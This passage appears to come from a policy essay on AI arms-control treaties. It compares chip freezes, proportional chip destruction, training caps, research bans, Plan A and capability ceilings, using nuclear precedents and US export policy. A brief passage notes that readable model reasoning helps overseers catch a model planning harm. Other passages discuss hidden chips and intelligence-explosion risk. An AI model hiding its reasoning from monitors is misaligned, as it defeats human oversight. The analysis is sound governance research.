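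The United States might have avoided this by banning MIRVs before the Soviets had any. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) says Kissinger joked with Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin about how clever Moscow was to suggest banning something only the Americans had. The Nixon administration offered a ban, but with inspection conditions it knew Moscow would refuse. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs. If A has better methods than B when talks begin, A may be just as reluctant to limit them, and may regret it once B has them too.

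The parallel with chips is limited because the two sides did not share a multiplier, as A and B do in the table of rules. The Soviets deployed MIRVs about four or five years after the Americans on land and seven years after them at sea. Methods for training AI have mostly spread faster. Once the Soviets had the technology, they still needed years to build and install new missiles, whereas B could apply a new method to all its chips within weeks of learning it. Under a chip freeze, the kind of change that took most of a decade after 1972 could therefore happen in one year.

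### Pakistan's objection to a fissile material cutoff

Pakistan has spent years blocking negotiations on a fissile material cutoff treaty, which it thinks would lock in a smaller stock than India's. The treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, but the usual proposals would leave existing stocks alone. Pakistan can block the talks because they would take place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which needs the consent of all 65 members to begin them.

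In June 2014 Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the conference that such a treaty would "freeze the discriminatory status quo" and leave Pakistan at a permanent disadvantage to India. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, reported his remarks in *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). Akram also complained that other countries had lifted nuclear trade restrictions for India but not for Pakistan. Pakistan had not softened its position by 2025, when it told a committee of the UN General Assembly that a cutoff without cuts in stocks was a "non-starter" and that the few states promoting one would give up nothing.

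The size of Pakistan's nuclear disadvantage against India depends on what one counts. IPFM estimated in 2014 that India had 0.57 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and Pakistan 0.17, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. India had also separated about 5 tonnes of plutonium from power-reactor fuel, outside international safeguards, and counting it raises the ratio to 33 to 1. But Pakistan had 3.1 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, while India's 2.7 tonnes of enriched uranium was less enriched and meant for naval reactors. Pakistan also had slightly more finished warheads, 100 to 120 against India's 90 to 110.

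Pakistan's counter-proposal made use of this by calling for safeguards on all fissile material except what was already in deployed warheads or in stored warhead components. That would have kept India's reactor plutonium out of weapons and left the two countries with roughly equal arsenals. IPFM suspected that Pakistan meant to exempt its whole stockpile by turning it into warhead components. B's negotiators could likewise ask for the limit to apply to a category in which B is close to A, such as the chips available to each side's largest project. A should expect B to reclassify its chips before the count.

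Pakistan also had a reason to delay that B may lack. Its third plutonium reactor had started up in 2013 and a fourth was under construction, so its stock was growing faster every year. In an interview with the ambassador, Arms Control Today summarised Pakistan's position as refusing to stop production until it had closed the gap. B, by contrast, falls further behind by waiting as long as A is buying chips at more than ten times B's rate. B will have the same reason to delay as Pakistan once its factories expand its stock faster than A's stock grows.

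### Fixed ratios in American export policy

American policymakers have debated for several years how much more compute the United States should have than China. Phillips-Robins and Tan recall that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, set the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other technologies. That aim has no upper limit, since under it a lead of 20 to 1 is better than 10 to 1, and 30 to 1 is better still.

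In an August 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its Republican chair, John Moolenaar, proposed limiting China's total compute to 10% of America's. The total would include chips made in China as well as chips sold there. Chinese customers could rent American cloud computing only on chips that met the same technical limits as exported chips.

The same letter calls for an "ever-widening gap" in compute between the two countries. This is consistent with a fixed 10% as long as America keeps buying chips. If A's stock grows from 10 units to 20 and B's from 1 to 2, the ratio stays at 10, but the gap grows from 9 units to 18. A Chinese reader who accepted the fixed 10% could still reasonably object to the widening gap.

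A 10% cap is hard to apply with the counts now available. If the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents, China's allowance is 1.4 million. ChinaTalk's narrowest total for China, 1.2 million, would leave room for another 200,000, but its broadest, 2.8 million, is already twice the allowance.

Moolenaar wanted the intelligence agencies to settle the matter with a yearly estimate. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial intelligence, and that one wrong figure would cause officials to approve or block a year of orders by mistake. Because chips last for several years, the effects would continue after the figure was corrected. They advise officials to decide in advance which error they would rather make, and to choose a stricter ratio if they are more worried about selling too much.

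In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act, a bill that gives more weight to the performance of each chip. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), American companies could sell chips up to 110% as good as those China makes in meaningful quantities, such as enough to meet a quarter of its annual demand. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved.

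But the bill keeps the cap on the total and tightens it. Officials would normally refuse a licence for any sale that would take adversaries' AI hardware above 5% of the American total, a ratio of 20 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the ratio for China is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. China would therefore already be over the limit, and the 110% figure would hardly matter, even though it sounds generous.

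The Commerce Department's January 2026 export rule uses a different ratio. It lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many of each chip model as American customers have bought. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (CNAS, 2026) calculates that this would allow sales equivalent to almost 900,000 H200 chips. American buyers have largely moved on to better models, so that figure should not rise much, and the ratio in practice sets a roughly fixed limit.

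CNAS points out that if exports stay fixed while American compute keeps tripling every year, the American lead will widen. At first, though, the exports would narrow it. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 900,000 of them would raise ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China from 1.8 million to 2.7 million. The American stock is 14 million, so the ratio would drop from about 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. But China may not accept the chips. Its customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary.

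Phillips-Robins and Tan consider sales of half the American quantity too generous and suggest a target of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1 for the total stocks. If the ratio is now 10 to 1 and the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents, a target of 8 to 1 would let China acquire another 350,000. They would also limit the quality of exports to that of China's own widely available chips. Nvidia could keep selling in China, and the United States would keep most of its lead. In the running example, B's lag would fall from 2.1 years to 1.9.

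These policies are unilateral. China has promised nothing in return, and the United States has not limited its own stock. CNAS notes that the administration can change the January rule at any time. An 8 to 1 treaty would require A to accept a ceiling and B to agree to permanent second place, as Japan did in 1922 when it accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The export debate suggests where American negotiators might start, since proposals in Washington range from 8 to 1 to 20 to 1.

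### Destroying a fraction of the chips

Two governments could agree that once AI reaches a certain level of capability, each will destroy the same fraction of its chips. Destruction is easy to check because inspectors can watch a machine crush a chip, but to confirm that a working chip isn't training a forbidden model, they would have to monitor what it does. Supporters admit that a well-run agreement on how to use the chips would be better, because it would leave them available for safety research and ordinary business. Scrapping surplus nuclear warheads costs the economy almost nothing because they have little other use, but even old chips can do valuable civilian work.

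The inspectors can destroy only the chips they know about. If they miss a share h of a stock and the treaty lets each side keep a fraction f of what they counted, the share that survives is

h + (1 − h) × f

Suppose inspectors miss 5% of the chips that a treaty requires an owner to give up. After a cut to 50%, the owner still has 52.5% of its original chips, so the error hardly matters. After a cut to 10%, it has 14.5%, which is 45% more than the treaty allows. After a cut to 1%, it has about 6%, or six times what the treaty allows.

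A given percentage error also matters far more in A's count than in B's. If A hides 5% of its 10 units, and both sides cut their declared stocks to 10%, A's hidden half unit alone is five times B's total of 0.1. A would have 1.45 units in all, for a ratio of 14.5. If B hides 5% and A hides nothing, B has 0.145 units against A's 1, and the ratio falls to 6.9. B therefore has more to fear from hidden chips in absolute terms, and should want the more thorough inspections.

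Supporters of proportional destruction think intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's stock to within about 5%, especially if both governments opened their records. Companies have so far had little reason to hide most of their purchases. Public estimates are much less precise. If inspectors accepted ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents but China really had 4.8 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range, destroying 90% of the estimated stock would leave China with 2.28 million, almost half its actual stock. The parties could start by halving their stocks, which tolerates small errors, and cut further only after recounting.

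The timing of the cut also matters, because destroying chips doesn't destroy the models already trained on them. Suppose reaching the 100-unit threshold triggers the cut. A reaches it after 2.1 years and trains a model with the new capability, and then both sides scrap 90% of their chips. A keeps the model, though it has fewer chips to run it on. B falls from 10 units of effective compute to 1 and needs another 4.2 years to reach the threshold instead of 2.1, so the cut doubles the time for which A alone has the capability.

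If the trigger is 30 units instead, the cut comes after one year, before A has the dangerous model. A crosses the 100-unit threshold after 4.2 years and B after 6.3. Both crossings come 2.1 years later than under a plain freeze, so the interval between them is unchanged. B should therefore insist on a trigger well below the capability it fears. Otherwise, B would have to make A delete the finished model, and inspectors would struggle to prove that A hadn't kept a copy.

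## Choosing limits on algorithms, training runs and capability

A treaty that limits only chips still allows efficiency gains to multiply what those chips can do. The parties could slow these gains by restricting the research that produces them. They could also cap the compute used in a single training run, or limit how capable a finished model may be.

Better methods also make a limit on chips harder to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size needs about two years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, which is probably too slow to be worth the risk of cheating. Once methods are 27 times as efficient, the same cluster can reach the same capability in 27 days. To restore the two-year wait, inspectors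 would have to find every H100. If efficiency kept tripling, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to reach that capability, and nobody has a good way to monitor those.

### Caps on training runs

A training cap limits the compute that anyone may use to train one model. A fixed cap allows more capable models every year, because improved algorithms get more capability from each operation.

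| Year | What a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP is worth in starting-date terms | Cap that would hold capability level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited it. After a year in which algorithmic efficiency tripled, a developer could train an equally good model within the cap.

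To hold capability constant, the cap has to fall as efficiency rises, and its drafters have to guess how fast. If they assume that efficiency triples each year and it actually rises tenfold, the cap will be 37 times too high after three years. The right rate could be higher still, because developers can distill older, larger models. At the median catch-up rate of 16 times a year, the cap would have to fall to 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the third year.

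One cap for both sides looks very favourable to B. Without it, A can put ten times as much compute as B into its best model. If the cap is low enough for B to reach, both can train models of the same size.

But the cap applies to each run separately. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP occupies 32 H100s for a year. If each country used all its chips for such runs, China, with an estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, could complete about 88,000 a year, and the United States, with 14 million, about 440,000. With five times as many runs, American developers could test more methods, keep the best results and train more specialised models. If the cap falls as methods improve, each run takes less compute, and the difference grows from 350,000 runs a year to over 9 million by the third year. The cap doesn't limit copies of finished models, so A's lead in copies still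 triples every year.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, set a limit of this kind. It capped each American or Soviet underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons but did not limit the size of either arsenal.

A training cap also leaves existing models in place. Suppose A's best model took 10^26 FLOP and B's took 10^25 before the parties agreed on a fixed cap of 10^24. New models would match B's old one after 2.1 years and A's after 4.2. If the cap instead fell as fast as the efficiency multiplier rose, new models would never match either, and A would keep the best model for as long as the treaty lasted. B should therefore ask for access to A's existing models, or for A to retire them, before it agrees to a falling cap.

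### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues combine a training cap with limits on research. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Their draft treaty, from November 2025, sets two thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model. For additional training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10^23.
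- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer has to submit its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing.

Smaller runs would need no permission. Within 120 days, each country would have to register its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and gather them in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running existing models.

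The research restrictions cover work that would make general AI models more capable or help someone evade the inspectors. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for them. First, training efficiency steadily triples each year. Second, a single discovery can bring much of that gain at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer made training 7.2 times as efficient, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, researchers might find an approach that hardly needs specialised chips, and chip inspections would then achieve very little.

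A research ban is much harder to verify than a chip count. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The number may be that small for the current approach to AI, but a ban also has to cover approaches nobody has thought of yet.

Even a partly successful ban would have mixed effects for B. If it cut the yearly efficiency gain from 3 to 1.5, the absolute gap after three years would be 30 units instead of 243, but B's lag in effective compute would grow from 2.1 years to 5.7. If it stopped progress completely, the gap would stay at 9 units and B would never reach A's present level. The shared training cap would reduce B's disadvantage because B could still train new models as large as A's, though it could train and run fewer models than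 A.

Under the draft, the United States and China would form the council that runs the agreement, with equal votes and a veto each, but the draft would not give them equal chip stocks. Members could normally sell chips to one another, so B could buy more from A's companies, subject to any limit on total production. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, so A could block sales to B's factories. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks.

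For hidden chips, they argue that the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". That makes sense for a danger that anyone with enough compute could create, whatever their share of the world's chips.

The vetoes make it hard to lower the cap over time. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A government that preferred the higher cap could block a lasting reduction by withholding its approval. It would be safer to write the schedule of reductions into the treaty and require both governments' agreement to stop it.

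### Holding methods back while chips multiply

Unlike a chip freeze, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would let chip stocks grow enormously but restrict the methods companies can use. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040. America and China would move their chips into data centres that both could audit, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a ceiling on capability that the two countries would raise together. Companies would publish their training code and algorithms, and regulators would decide which methods to allow.

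*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, explains why most of the growth should come from chips. Governments can guard chips, but algorithms leak to secret projects. Extra chips also let developers choose safer methods that need more compute. For example, a model that reasons in readable text may be less efficient than one that reasons in numbers people can't interpret, but its developers have a better chance of noticing if it is planning something harmful.

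Publishing the algorithms gives B the same methods as A and reduces the commercial reward for inventing new ones. It also helps secret projects, which by one estimate could use 38% of all progress under full publication, compared with 7% if governments kept the algorithms as secret as they could.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that the world's chip stock would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of it, China 20% and other countries 45%. Each side would also keep a reserve at its pre-deal level, when the United States had 80%, China 8% and other countries 12%, so the ratio between the United States and China in these reserves would be 10 to 1, as in the running example.

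To compare Plan A with a freeze on chips, suppose the world starts with 12.5 units, of which country A has 10, country B has 1 and other countries have 1.5. Suppose also that the world's effective compute grows 10,000-fold in ten years under both plans. All of this growth comes from chips under Plan A and from better methods under the freeze.

| Plan | A and B after 10 years | Ratio | Absolute gap | B's lag |
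|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 43,750 and 25,000 | 1.75 | 18,750 | 1.2 years |
| Frozen chips, better methods | 100,000 and 10,000 | 10 | 90,000 | 2.5 years |

The lag under Plan A assumes that chip stocks are growing by about 60% a year by then, as in the plan's figures for the late 2030s. B does better under Plan A on all three measures, though it might also worry about A's allies. If those allies owned all the chips in other countries, A's side would have four times B's stock. In practice, methods would also improve under Plan A. The estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* assume that half the progress in capability comes from algorithms and data.

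A gives up most of its lead, so the plan depends on A fearing uncontrolled AI more than it fears B. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's motive is simpler because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, questions whether China sees itself as losing, given its lead in batteries, robots and electricity. One of the plan's authors replies there that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal.

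The same critique points out that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which methods to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while in use, which American regulators think is dangerous. The two presidents threaten each other until they agree to ban the method. The author who replied defends leaving such cases to negotiation and thinks even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation. But B starts with less bargaining power than A, so B in particular should want a written procedure.

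### What happens if the agreement collapses

Forethought objects that Plan A's extra chips would make a collapse much more dangerous. It fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. By 2040, with 10,000 times the chips, an explosion that would have taken a year could take less than a day. Developers could also immediately start using methods that had been published but banned.

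A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replies that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week to run, more chips won't shorten it. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could fit a year of progress into a day, but even if it took a few weeks, governments would have very little time to react.

The model of self-accelerating research gives a milder figure. In this model, the speed of research is proportional to chips raised to the power λ. The AI Futures Project's estimate corresponds to a λ of 0.7, but with the earlier illustrative value of 0.3, 10,000 times the chips would make research 16 times faster, so a year of progress would take about three weeks. If the same growth came from better methods and the return on research were 1, research would be no faster than before, because ideas would have become harder to find. Forethought's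 basic point therefore holds even if the effect is much smaller than it fears.

Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within America's reach. Chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the aim is to make progress reversible, so that both sides would fall back on their reserves if the deal failed.

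Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. The other side would retaliate, so destroying its data centres would wreck the attacker's own economy too, and China would fall from about half of America's compute to a tenth. Whether this makes B weaker depends on which contest formula is right. In the ratio form, B's chance of winning falls from 36% to 9% when both sides fall back on their reserves. In the difference form with k at 0.1, it rises from almost nothing to 29%, because the absolute gap shrinks from 18,750 units to 9. If B's leaders judge their chances by the ratio, A has good reason to doubt their threat.

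Growing stocks also make hidden chips harder to rule out. If inspectors miss 0.5% of the world's chips, they miss 0.06 units at the start and 625 units after ten years, which is more than 60 times A's original stock. To keep the hidden amount at 0.06 units, they could miss only one chip in two million.

Forethought would rather the parties stopped building chips and chip factories and let methods improve slowly. They could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but nobody would want to destroy valuable data centres and factories once they existed. Forethought admits that more efficient methods may be harder to make safe and more likely to leak, and it is not sure which plan is better overall.

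As one remedy for leaks, Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work best at large scale, since a small secret project couldn't use them well. With a scale effect as large as the move to transformers (an s of 0.35), a project with one two-hundredth of A's chips would have a disadvantage of about 1,280:1 instead of 200:1. But the remedy would also hurt B, whose disadvantage would grow from 10:1 to about 22:1.

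The choice depends largely on how long the parties expect the agreement to last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At those odds, starting with frozen chips seems more prudent, although B would have to accept a longer lag and a tenfold disadvantage.

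### Ceilings on capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A capability limit therefore needs a measure that developers can check during training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity in November 2026. Because lower perplexity is better, a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity.

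A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up.

In his reply for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected to the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection matters a great deal when chip stocks are unequal, because if both sides had reached the limit, A could still use ten times as much compute as B for reinforcement learning, and its models would be better than B's at the same perplexity.

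The measurements would also have to be very precise. Under the loss formula of Gundlach and colleagues, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs about 60% more effective compute to lower its loss by 0.01, so a measurement error of 0.01 would hide a difference of that size.

Suppose the parties find a better measure and set the ceiling at the capability that 30 units of effective compute can produce. Each side trains with its whole stock until it reaches the ceiling. The table shows the number of copies of a model of fixed ability.

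| Year | Training level of A and B (units) | Gap in training level | Copies A and B can run (thousands) | Gap in copies (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 1 | 9 | 10 and 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 30 and 3 | 27 | 30 and 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 30 and 9 | 21 | 90 and 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 30 and 27 | 3 | 270 and 27 | 243 |
| 4 | 30 and 30 | 0 | 810 and 81 | 729 |

B's best model becomes as good as A's early in the fourth year, but A can still run ten times as many copies. If B fears A's larger AI workforce, it also needs a limit on chips or on the number of copies.

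If the ceiling rises too quickly, B never catches up. Suppose the ceiling starts at A's present level. If it stays fixed, B reaches it after 2.1 years. If it rises by 50% a year, B needs 3.3 years, and if it doubles each year, 5.7 years. If it triples each year, A can keep training at full speed, so B stays behind.

B also has to consider who may pass each step. If a company could move up as soon as it had shown its own safeguards, A's companies would probably go first and B would fall behind again. If neither side could move up until both were ready, B could delay A by working slowly on safety. A deadline for B, with help from A's safety researchers, might be an acceptable compromise.

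B would also lose its equality in quality if the agreement ended. If the parties abandoned the 30-unit ceiling after three years, A could immediately train a model with 270 units and pass the 100-unit threshold for breaking into networks. B would have only 27 units and would need another 14 months to reach the threshold.

### A procedure for drafters

1. Write down the danger the treaty is meant to reduce. For a rival with a better model, compare training levels or capability. For a rival with more AI workers, compare copies. For a model that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, use the level at which it becomes possible.
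2. Choose one quantity to hold constant, and state its unit and starting date. A promise to keep "the balance" could mean the ratio, the absolute gap or the time lag.
3. Calculate the other two for each year of the treaty. Repeat the calculation with efficiency gains of 3 and 10 times a year, and with a slowdown in research.
4. Work out when each side would cross any threshold that matters, both under the treaty and if it collapsed.
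5. Set the review dates from the growth rate of the multiplier.

The table shows the second and third steps for the running example. B keeps one unit of chips in every row. Efficiency triples every year in the first two rows, and in the last row a research limit holds the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5.

| Held constant | A's chips after 3 years | Ratio | Absolute gap | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
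| Ratio | 10 | 10 | 243 | 2.1 years |
| Absolute gap | 1.33 | 1.33 | 9 | 3 months |
| Time lag, with slower research | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.1 years |

For the review dates, the parties first decide how far the multiplier may rise before they meet again. The interval in years is

ln(allowed rise) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If they allow it to double between meetings, they should meet every seven and a half months when efficiency triples each year, and every three and a half months when efficiency rises tenfold each year. Annual meetings would be too infrequent in both cases.

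Before each meeting, a technical body could measure how much compute the latest methods need to reach a fixed set of test scores. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would already see the medium-sized training runs that could supply this information. The parties should also agree to meet within weeks of any sudden jump in efficiency, since another discovery as valuable as the transformer could bring almost two years of expected progress at once.
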